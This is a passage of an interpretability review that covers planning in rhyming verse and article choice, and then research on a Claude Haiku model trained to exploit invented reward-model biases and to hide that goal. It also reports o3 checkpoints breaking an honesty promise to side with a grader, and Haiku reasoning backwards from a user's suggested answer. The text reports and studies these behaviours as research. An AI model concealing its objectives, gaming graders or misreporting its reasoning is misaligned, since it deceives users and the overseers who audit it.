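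Other models adjust their replies more finely to a child's age. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations. In one task, a boy puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, his mother moves it to a drawer, and the simulated child has to say where the boy will look. The simulated children gave more correct answers and used more complex language as their age increased. A similar test could ask Haiku for the square root of 25 while raising the age of the child it plays from four to twelve. If Haiku uses its knowledge of what a child of each age would know, it should start answering only at the older ages, and the features for the child's age should control when it does.

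Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, recommend describing all dialogue agents as playing roles, so that people can use everyday psychological words without attributing human traits to the underlying model. On this view, the assistant is also a role, which fine-tuning has made the default. The Batkin prompts fit that description, since Haiku declined to guess only when the text was a conversation with the assistant. The norm against guessing seems to depend on the assistant features, and assigning Haiku a different role can override it. In another model, the assistant features also carry a trained-in goal.

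## Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes verse from left to right, but a rhyme restricts a line's last word from the start. To see how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles this, Lindsey and colleagues asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku's most probable second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Haiku could have improvised, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word. This is risky, because few words both rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after "like a starving". It could also have planned, choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line that leads to it. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find improvisation.

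### Candidate words at the line break

The attribution graph for "rabbit" instead led back to the newline token between the two lines, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" fed features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". These fed "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line. The newline token therefore looked like a planning site, the position where a representation of a later word forms and from which it influences the text.

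To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature taken from another poem. They did this at one token after another and measured the probability of a different final word. The intervention had an effect only at the line break. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only there, so suppressing them elsewhere might be expected to do little. But injecting "green" also worked only at the line break, even though "green" was not part of the original plan at any position.

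They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests the injected feature represents the animal as well as the word.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their transcoder may have missed some of these features, or Haiku may not always plan. The 70 percent figure doesn't show which explanation is right, because it measures how often Haiku can follow a plan that researchers insert.

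### How a planned word can serve as a standard

A planned word can act as a standard for the words before it, because each possible next word either helps the line reach it or doesn't. After "His hunger was", both "like" and "a" are grammatical. If the line has to end in "rabbit", "like" is the better choice, since it makes sense to compare hunger to a rabbit but not to call it one. If the line has to end in "habit", "a" works well.

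The rhyme word Haiku planned also affected the words leading up to it. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features at the line break fed into features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The first line was the same with and without the suppression, so the change in wording came from the change in the planned word.

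A learned association could explain part of this. Animals often appear in comparisons, so "rabbit" features might promote "like a" whether or not the phrase helps the line reach "rabbit". The poems with injected words make a single fixed association less plausible, because Haiku's route to the target word also depended on the poem's subject. It reached "green" through a meadow in a poem about moonlight and through "shelves lined with stories" in a poem about books. A stronger test would start the second line with "His hunger was a" and keep the "rabbit" features active. If Haiku still ended the line sensibly with "rabbit", it would be adapting its wording to a goal that the opening had made harder to reach.

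A planned word can also shape a line when it doesn't rhyme. When researchers injected "green", which doesn't rhyme with "light", Haiku wrote a line suited to "green" and did not restore the rhyme. In the ordinary circuit, the rhyme helps select candidate words, and a candidate then shapes the line. Once researchers had replaced the candidate, the rhyme's influence was evidently too weak to override the replacement.

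### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen turned the rabbit example into a definition of latent planning, meaning planning that a model does not write out. The model must have an internal representation of a word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later than the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write a context in which the word or concept fits.

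Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin" before it writes "is Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the model was planning forward. It was also planning backward only if the representation helped produce "is", which is unlikely because predicting "is" doesn't require knowing the capital.

Both conditions are causal, so finding information about a later word inside the model isn't enough to show planning. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its later outputs from its internal state, even though the task requires no planning. Hanna and Ameisen also give a less artificial example, in which they gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence introducing an animal. Probes on the last token of the prompt could often predict which of four common animals a model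 would choose. In Llama-3 8B, the probes scored 0.6 to 0.7 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

The researchers then replaced the state at that token, in every layer, with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in less than 10 percent of cases, and usually the animal did not change. The sentences also showed little sign of backward planning. One introduced "a small, curious fox", but both adjectives would suit most animals.

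### "An" before "accountant"

Choosing between "a" and "an" is a much easier test than writing verse. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" here, a model has to anticipate the word "accountant". All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but only the 14B model was also reliable with "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a".

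In the 14B model's graph, "accountant" features fed "say an" features. Setting the features for planned words to zero made "an" less likely in examples the model had got right. Raising them to five times their normal activation made "an" more likely in examples the model had got wrong, including in the 4B and 8B models. Boosting random features did not have this effect. Neither intervention had much effect where "a" was correct, perhaps because "a" is so common that models write it by default.

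Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" features directly raise the score of "an" with no intermediate step that selects an article. They repeated the intervention with all other features frozen, so that only direct effects remained. These effects were much weaker, which means most of the influence passed through other features.

The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit. Hanna and Ameisen address this with sentences about counting, in which the model has to write "there is 1 dog" or "there are 3 dogs". A model is less likely to store "is 1 dog" as a unit. The smaller models could work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so they didn't use the number to choose the verb.

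The planned word also affected grammar in Chinese, where the noun determines which measure word comes before it, somewhat like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". When the researchers swapped the features for planned nouns between ten sentences, the models produced the measure word suited to the new noun in 20 to 52 percent of cases, and larger models generally did better. But in Spanish, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", the models had few planning features and the interventions had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan for particular tasks rather than having one general planning mechanism.

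### Rhyming in open models

Qwen3 models seem to do most of the computation for a rhyme late in the line. Hanna and Ameisen had them complete 985 couplets, and the 14B model rhymed about 60 percent of the time. In the larger models' graphs, "near end of line" features make the model attend back to the end of the first line. Features for that line's final sound, such as "rhymes with -ayed", then become active in the second line and promote a rhyming word. Strengthening the "near end of line" features early in the line made most of the models rhyme more than two tokens too soon.

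To look for planning, the researchers suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and activated those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without this intervention, then had the model supply it while steering towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after both kinds of line, so it did not seem to have worded the steered lines to lead up to that rhyme.

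Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models at a single token, with a vector calculated as follows:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average state for the new rhyme − average state for the original rhyme)

Both averages came from the same layer and position, over 85 first lines per rhyme. Adding the vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. In most cases it did so about as often as the model rhymed without steering.

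To test for backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. After a line ending in "brick", Gemma-2-9B had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick", so it was given only "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model still tends to supply a word that rhymes with "brick", the wording of the second line must itself lead towards that rhyme. All the models supplied a rhyming word more often than chance. Lines written while a model was steered towards a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as well as ordinary lines led to theirs.

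These results conflict less than they seem to. Weak backward planning could produce both, because the two tests differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering while the model chose the last word. The steering could produce the new rhyme after almost any wording, so a small effect of the wording itself would be hard to detect. Maar and colleagues removed both influences on that choice and required only a result above chance.

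Some of that planning may cover only a few words. Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific upcoming word in a minority of couplet graphs, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". In the test by Maar and colleagues, a line that stops at "in the" would make "night" more likely even if the model had not planned the rest of the line. When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features in ordinary stories, at most 10 percent of the outputs were coherent, contained the word and had adapted the preceding words to fit it.

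Maar and colleagues also steered models between answers such as "eye" and "heart". In all 23 models, including small ones, steering towards "heart" made the model write "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun. Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models failed to write "an" at all, but a planned word can make an article more likely without making it the most likely choice.

A counting question provides stronger evidence that steering changed the planned answer and not just the grammar. Maar and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B a prompt in which 4 of 7 keys were lost. When they steered it from the answer 3 towards 1, it wrote "is" in 93 percent of cases and "1" in 58 percent. When they instead added "is" to the prompt without steering, it never answered "1", so the verb alone could not have caused the wrong number.

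### Information at the line break that models do not use

Steering at the last word of the first line gives limited evidence of planning. A model that improvises must also use that word to choose a rhyme, so changing the word's representation should change the rhyme even without planning. Changing the rhyme by steering at the line break would be more informative, because it would mean the model had carried the rhyme forward before starting the next line.

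In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families to predict the word that a model would use to complete a rhyme. They used 1,000 couplets for training and 200 others for testing. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break was clearly more accurate than one at the first token of the second line. The probes could therefore decode the rhyme before these models began the second line.

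To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the state at one position with the state from a prompt that had a different rhyme. For example, the first line ended in "fright" in one prompt and "fear" in the other. The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they replaced the state in every layer.

| Model | State replaced at last word | State replaced at line break |
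|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time, the last word lost most of its influence around layer 30 while the line break gained influence. The effect at the line break peaked at 63 percent in layer 33. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 48 to 78 percent, because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts.

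They traced most of the effect to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which carry information from the last word to the line break. Altering only what these heads carried from the last word produced the new rhyme in 57 percent of cases, about nine tenths of the peak rate. Altering random sets of heads never produced the new rhyme.

Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B thus encode the rhyme at the line break but don't seem to use it there. Ma and Rui suggest that if a model attends to the rhyming word from the line break, some information about that word will end up there even if no later step uses it. As with any failure of the causal-use test, a backup could also hide a real contribution. The researchers replaced the line break but left the last word unaltered, so the models could still get the original rhyme from that word.

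Gemma-3-27B itself has such a backup. It still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked all later attention to either the last word or the line break, but not when they blocked both. When the two positions conflicted in Ma and Rui's experiment, the line break usually prevailed in Gemma-3-27B, and the last word in the other models.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for a planning site in four smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word's feature at the line break had a strong effect, but at the start of the next line rather than at the rhyme. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 lines. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", starts with the injected word but keeps the original rhyme.

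Jacopin's method for finding features favoured those that directly promote a word, so it might have missed the ones that would reveal a plan. Another experiment on Gemma 2 2B avoided this problem by replacing the whole state at the line break with the state from a poem that differed only in the word setting the rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. The two states did differ, so the line break encoded something about the last word, but replacing one state with the other had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

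An earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), reported finding the same planning site as in Haiku in two of these small models. According to a later correction, the position where injecting a word worked was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word. Injecting a word there would also work in a model that improvises, because it promotes the word just as the model is about to choose one.

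### Planning in one task and improvising in another

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B. The model completed the rhyme with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so by the researchers' criteria the model had improvised the rhyme rather than planned it.

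The same model met the researchers' criteria for planning in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1. A feature promoting "1" was already active at the word "sorted", well before the model needed the number. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing a comma, and "1" never appeared. This shows that the early feature mattered, but any disruption that made the model close the bracket early would also have removed the "1". Replacing the feature with one for "0" and getting a program that sorts by the first element would be stronger evidence of backward planning.

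These results consistently show that language models can prepare for a word before they write it, at least when the word is close. Gemma-3-27B can control a rhyme from the line break, while most other open models tested do not. Size alone does not explain the difference, since Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in Gemma-2-9B and Ma and Rui found almost none in the larger Llama-3.1-70B. Something about the Gemma models' design or training presumably matters too, but neither study identifies it.

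Even the Gemma result only partly replicates the rabbit example. Haiku represented particular words at the line break, while the experiments on Gemma-3-27B mostly changed which sound the line ended with. The model could represent that sound without yet representing a specific word. Maar and colleagues tested this by steering towards "night" or "light", which rhyme. The probability of the chosen word changed by at most 50 percentage points in Gemma-3-27B and 20 in Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-3-27B therefore seems to represent something about the specific word, but the evidence that a specific word at the line break shapes the whole line comes mainly from Haiku.

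### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues also found Haiku working backwards in arithmetic. The problem required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly, but its written reasoning gave it as 0.8, the value needed to get 4. In the graph, the 0.8 came from the suggested 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, and inhibiting the features for either number made Haiku less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. On a similar problem that required the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate, changing the suggestion did not change the final answer. The user's number shaped the earlier steps much as "rabbit" shaped the line of verse, although here the steps were supposed to determine the answer.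 The graph does not show why Haiku attended to the suggestion, because it holds attention fixed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features for sycophancy or for using hints were involved, but they did not trace any.

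## A model trained to please its reward model

The planned rhyme and the user's suggested answer acted as goals for a single line or problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Claude Haiku a goal that applied across conversations, which was to write whatever reward models supposedly score highly. They also trained it to hide this goal, to test whether teams of researchers could discover it. Lindsey and colleagues later drew attribution graphs of the model. Because Marks and colleagues had recorded which behaviors they trained and which they left out, it is easier than usual to tell whether the model learned a general policy or a collection of habits.

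### Reward models and their biases

A reward model is a second model that scores a language model's responses during fine-tuning. Developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, so that its scores predict which responses people would prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to write high-scoring responses. This is much cheaper than paying people to judge every response, but the language model learns to write responses that score well, which can differ from the responses people want.

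Real reward models make systematic mistakes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the preferences of reward models with those of people, using pairs of responses that differed in a chosen quality. The two differed most on vagueness and jargon, but also substantially on length and sycophancy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where each gave the right answer the highest score when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested an answer, all five showed a statistically significant bias towards agreeing.

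Marks and colleagues used invented biases instead. They wrote documents about a fictional University of Oxford study that found 52 biases in reward models. One was that reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate. *Diff Mining* (2026) quotes another, that reward models prefer Spanish responses containing a color word.

### Training on some biases and not others

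*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes how Marks and colleagues trained the model. They first trained it to predict the text of the fictional documents, which taught it about the biases. They then fine-tuned it on responses that exploited the biases and continued with reinforcement learning, leaving five biases out of this second stage to use as tests. They also penalized the model for mentioning the biases, so it concealed its goal when users asked about it. This concealment also matched the documents, which described reward models as giving extremely low scores to responses that admit a model's behavior might come from flaws in its training.

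One of the five test biases was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Marks and colleagues never trained the model to write such verses, but it wrote them more often as they trained it on other biases. The same happened with the test biases generally.

If the model had learned only a separate habit for each trained bias, practising those habits should not have made it exploit the untrained ones. Learning to add chocolate to recipes, for example, does not prepare a model to write a verse about a poem. The behaviors are alike in that the documents describe them all as things reward models like. The increase therefore suggests that training strengthened a general tendency to do what reward models supposedly prefer, and that the documents taught the model what those preferences are. The untrained biases are the new instances that the common-cause test requires.

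The documents alone may have made the model somewhat more likely to exploit the test biases, since a model that reads about verses at the end of poems might start writing them. But the model had learned from the documents before the second stage, so they cannot easily explain an increase during that stage.

A further test used biases that appeared only in the prompt. As Sheshadri and colleagues describe it, the model reads several news articles, one of which reports a preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and then answers a question about a different article. In some versions the preference belongs to reward models, and in others to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. During training, the gap between how often the Haiku model followed reward models' preferences and how often it followed other people's grew by 11 percentage points. A tendency to copy any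 preference mentioned in the prompt would not produce this gap.

A model can get better at the behaviors it was trained on without becoming more inclined to please reward models in new ways. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and compared two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates high-scoring responses, made it exploit the trained biases more but the test biases less. Direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns from the contrast between high- and low-scoring responses, made it exploit both more.

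However, the drop on the test biases may simply result from imperfect filtering of the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove every example in which a test bias could have applied, but they may have missed some where the response did not exploit the bias, and imitating those would teach the model to ignore the test biases. Even the better-trained Llama model barely distinguished reward models' preferences from people's in the news-article test, so its general tendency seems weaker than Haiku's.

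### A bias feature active in every dialogue

To look for the goal inside the Haiku model, Lindsey and colleagues trained a new cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features. They trained it on pretraining text, including the fictional documents, but not on any dialogues or examples of biased responses. One feature represented the biases in the fictional study. In pretraining text, it was active almost exclusively on mentions of the study or the biases it described.

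They then wrote 100 short questions and statements as dialogues between a human and an assistant, and the bias feature was active in all 100. Without the dialogue format, it was active in only one of the same texts, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases concerns poems.

Five other features that seemed related to the biases followed a similar pattern. They were active in 19 to 100 percent of the dialogues but in at most 3 percent of the plain texts. The texts that activated them most strongly were harder to interpret, so their labels are less certain.

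The choice of training text makes the main feature's label more credible. The transcoder learned the feature from documents about the biases, and the feature was also active in dialogues. A transcoder trained on this model's dialogues might instead have learned a feature for dialogues in general, which researchers could have mistaken for one about biases. The drawback is that the usual penalty on having many active features never applied to dialogues, so a feature might be active there by accident.

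In the attribution graphs, assistant features feed directly into the bias features. Lindsey and colleagues infer that fine-tuning tied the biases to the assistant character because the assistant had learned to exploit them. Consistent with this, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that a later technique, the Jacobian lens, detects "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's responses, even to unrelated questions.

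Sheshadri and colleagues found a more selective feature in their Llama version. It was active on the fictional documents and where the model exploited a bias, for instance by recommending a film or adding needless decimal places. This is a promising sign of a shared mechanism, but the evidence is correlational, and in the original Llama model the same feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text.

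### Verses, emergency calls and chocolate

A feature that is active in every dialogue can't determine which bias to exploit, so that information has to come from the rest of the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues drew three graphs that show how the feature combines with this information. In each case they also inhibited the bias features in the model itself.

| Response | Trained directly? | Normal result | Bias features inhibited |
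|---|---|---|---|
| Verse about the poem itself | No | About 48% | About 12% |
| Advice to call 911 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Advice to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Chocolate as a soup ingredient | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

In the first example, a user asks for a one-line poem. The model writes one and then adds a rhyme about the pleasure of writing it. Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph from "And", the first word of the addition. The bias features and some poetry features both activate features for adding to a text that seems finished, and some of those features for adding text promote "And now". Inhibiting the bias features lowered the odds of an added verse like this by a factor of almost seven.

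The bias features might act as a gate, so that poetry leads to an extra verse only when these features are active. The published results do not establish this because they do not cover all four on/off combinations of the bias and poetry features, which are needed to rule out an additive circuit.

In the second example, a user asks for the top law schools. The model lists five, comments on their reputation, and then changes the subject. Lindsey and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from that point. In 21, the model told the user to call 911, the American emergency number, if, for example, they witnessed a crime. In 28, it encouraged the user to vote. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to advice about calling 911 in discussions of law and to encouragement to vote in discussions of politics.

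The graph shows the bias features combining with features for law. Together they promote phrases such as "by the way" and features for contacting the authorities and for voting. After Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the bias features, only 3 of 50 continuations mentioned 911 and none mentioned voting. The same features thus supported a behavior the model had practised and one it had not.

In the third example, the user asks the model to name the best ingredient for a soup in one word, and it answers "Chocolate". The bias features promote this answer weakly, both directly and through features for baking ingredients. Features for herbs and other ordinary ingredients promote it more strongly and directly, without involving the bias features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training gave the model a direct habit of mentioning chocolate whenever the subject is recipes, in addition to its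 more general circuit for exploiting biases.

Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". This can happen even if the features contribute little, because a small contribution can decide between answers with close scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct route adds 4 to the score of "chocolate", the bias features add 1, and "vegetables" has a score of 4.5. "Chocolate" wins 5 to 4.5, but without the bias features it loses 4.5 to 4. Lindsey and colleagues also pushed the features to negative values, which could lower the score further than removing their contribution would. The changed answer therefore shows that the bias features can affect the choice, but the graph is the better guide to how much they normally contribute.

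### A policy and a habit with the same output

The word "Chocolate" alone does not show whether the model was following a general policy of pleasing reward models or a habit of adding chocolate to recipes. In this model, both contribute to the answer. The biases the model was not trained to exhibit are more informative because it had no chance to practise a separate habit for each one.

Direct training does not always produce such a strong habit. The model was also trained to encourage people to vote, but it stopped giving this advice entirely when Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the bias features. Mentioning chocolate may become a habit more easily because it takes only one word and can follow almost any mention of food, but the three graphs are too few to test that explanation.

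Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a model report behaviors it acquired in fine-tuning. Across 100 general questions, the Llama version with the add-on reported 16 of the 52 biases, including one of the untrained ones, compared with 2 without the add-on. None of its answers described trying to maximize a reward model's score.

This doesn't necessarily favor a collection of habits over a single policy, because Shenoy and colleagues had trained the add-on on models with specific behaviors to report. It may have learned to name behaviors but not the reason for them. The Llama version had also been trained to conceal its goal. Before that training, it could explain its odd habits by citing biases in reward models, though it may have just been repeating the documents.

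Researchers could better separate the policy from the habit by training the model on new documents saying that reward models now penalise chocolate. The model should then stop suggesting chocolate if it follows a policy of pleasing reward models, but continue if the suggestions are a habit.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used this approach on other models. They studied graders, meaning any automated process that scores a model's outputs. For each test, they trained two copies of a model on separate sets of documents, which attributed opposite preferences to the grader. Each set always gave a rival authority, such as the developer's leadership, the preference opposite to the grader's. Otherwise, a model might have inferred that users or developers wanted the same thing as the grader.

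They measured how strongly a model sided with the grader as

gap = logit(rate when the grader favors the behavior) − logit(rate when the grader disfavors it)

where logit(p) = log[p/(1 − p)]. A habit that ignores the grader gives a gap of about zero, however common the behavior is.

In one experiment, a model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. Højmark and colleagues tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run for capabilities, without safety training. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to the published rates.

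| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint mostly did what the documents described the grader as rewarding, even when they described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite. A habit of honesty or of finishing tasks would not reverse when the described preference did. The result also fits a general policy better than the chocolate example does, because the preference changes while the task stays the same.

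### The objection that researchers planted the goal

Marks and colleagues invented the biases, wrote the documents and rewarded the model for acting on the biases. Finding a circuit for the goal afterwards shows that a language model can have such a circuit and that attribution graphs can sometimes reveal it, but not that ordinary training produces one.

The way researchers plant a goal may also make it unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking cakes. It compared each model's internal activity on the first few words of unrelated web text before and after this training. The differences revealed what the training was about, and an AI agent given them identified the broad subject more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models.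 The paper attributes these traces to overfitting, since every training example had the same theme. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces.

The bias feature in the Haiku model differs somewhat in that it was almost never active on plain text. But the model learned to exploit biases from dialogues, so overfitting could also have made the feature active in every dialogue and almost nowhere else. Its constant activity in dialogues is therefore poor evidence of how a goal would appear in a model that acquired it through ordinary training. This objection applies less to the evidence from untrained biases, since overfitting to the trained biases would not by itself explain why the untrained ones became more common.

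The o3 results resolve part of the objection. Højmark and colleagues planted information about what the grader preferred, but they did not train the checkpoints to act on it. The tendency to side with the grader grew during a run intended to improve capabilities. But these experiments measured only behavior, so they do not identify a circuit.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, provides some evidence from the model's internal activity. Anthropic studied a somewhat different version of the model, in which nobody had planted a goal of pleasing graders. In some coding environments used for training, the model often represented internally that a grader would score its work, but it rarely mentioned this in its text. The representation usually seemed passive, but sometimes it concerned how to satisfy the grader.

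To test whether grader awareness affected behavior, the researchers steered the model against directions representing it. They found these directions by comparing the model's activity on a plain statement that the assistant is writing code with its activity on statements that also mention grading. Steering made the model less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or declare that it was following instructions. It also lowered the model's reward, as one would expect if graders had encouraged these habits. Steering mostly changed presentation, and the researchers saw no large increase in misaligned behavior.

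This is much closer to ordinary training than the experiment by Marks and colleagues, but it provides less detail about the mechanism. The researchers could not find features for grader awareness with sparse autoencoders, so they steered with broad directions and did not trace paths between features. The representation was also much weaker in transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of the model than in the training environments, whereas the planted bias feature was active in every dialogue tested. When the researchers edited training prompts to resemble real use, the presentation habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly. Other aspects of the training prompts must therefore encourage these habits too, much as the Haiku model could get from ordinary ingredients to chocolate without using its bias features.

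## Ethical principles placed in a model's internal reasoning

Researchers can also try to give a model a good goal. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In the paper's last experiment, they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles when someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved more honestly in tasks where nobody interrupted it.

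The researchers used the Jacobian lens, not an attribution graph. The lens lists the words that an internal state makes a model more likely to say, on average across many contexts.

### How the Jacobian lens works

An attribution graph describes a single prompt, whereas the lens describes what a state tends to make the model say across prompts in general. Let h(l, t) be the residual-stream vector at layer l and token position t. A small change to this vector alters the vectors after the last layer, both at the same position and at later ones. The lens averages these effects:

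Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

The average covers a thousand passages of ordinary text, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. Each derivative is a Jacobian, like the matrix in the formula for an edge, except that here attention is free to change. To read a state h, researchers multiply it by Jₗ and convert the result into word probabilities, as the model does after its last layer:

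lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(Jₗ × h))

W is the matrix that turns a final vector into logits, and norm rescales the vector first.

Averaging across contexts separates a general disposition from an effect specific to one context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pushing the state in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in each of three contexts, while pushing it in another direction raises the score by 6 in one context and lowers it by 3 in the other two. The average effect is 2 for the first direction and 0 for the second, so the lens registers only the first. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the lens favors "coherent" directions in general, and that this preference explains earlier results obtained with it. A list of words from the lens therefore shows only part of what the model represents.

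The lens also can't name concepts that take more than one token, so "blackmail" appears as "black". In an informal update from October 2026, Anthropic reports that some token positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. A revised lens that mostly discards these positions finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in the residual stream. Researchers can strengthen or remove a direction, or swap it for another. Gurnee and colleagues also tried using these directions as the nodes of an attribution graph, but most of the influence on the output flowed through parts of the model's activity that the directions did not capture.

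### The claim that models have a workspace

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the representations a model could put into words also carry its silent reasoning. They take the idea from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialized processors working separately, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small workspace that all of them can read. Their claim is about how language models use information, not whether they have experiences.

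In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 word directions were typically active at once, and they accounted for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's activity. But they had a large effect on its answers to questions that take more than one step. The researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the model answered 6. Similar swaps produced the predicted answer to 70 percent of 50 such questions.

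The researchers also tested whether the word directions matter more than other representations of the same concept. For 90 questions, they found a representation of the unspoken step without using the lens and split it into a part that a few word directions could express and a remainder. Swapping the first part, which typically held 10 to 15 percent of the variance, changed the answer as predicted 61 percent of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28 percent of the time, and 6 percent when they also kept that concept's word directions at their original values.

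Evans held that a belief must serve many distinct projects, and some of these representations nearly meet that standard. Swapping the representation of "France" for that of "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, but swaps between numbers, made at the same strength, failed in all 48.

Other processing bypasses these directions. When the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one, the model named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A well-practised refusal might likewise need no ethical words in the workspace, so a norm could have an effect even if the lens showed no such words.

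Anthropic invited outside experts to comment. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, accept that the model makes information globally available. They consider the evidence that it monitors itself preliminary and want better evidence of ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of a content into the workspace, although experiments added after their first draft suggest that it occurs. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, accepts the paper's key claims in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* but expects the lens to have limited practical uses, such as generating hypotheses about odd behavior. He also replicated some of the findings on an open model, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

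### Norms that appear in the lens

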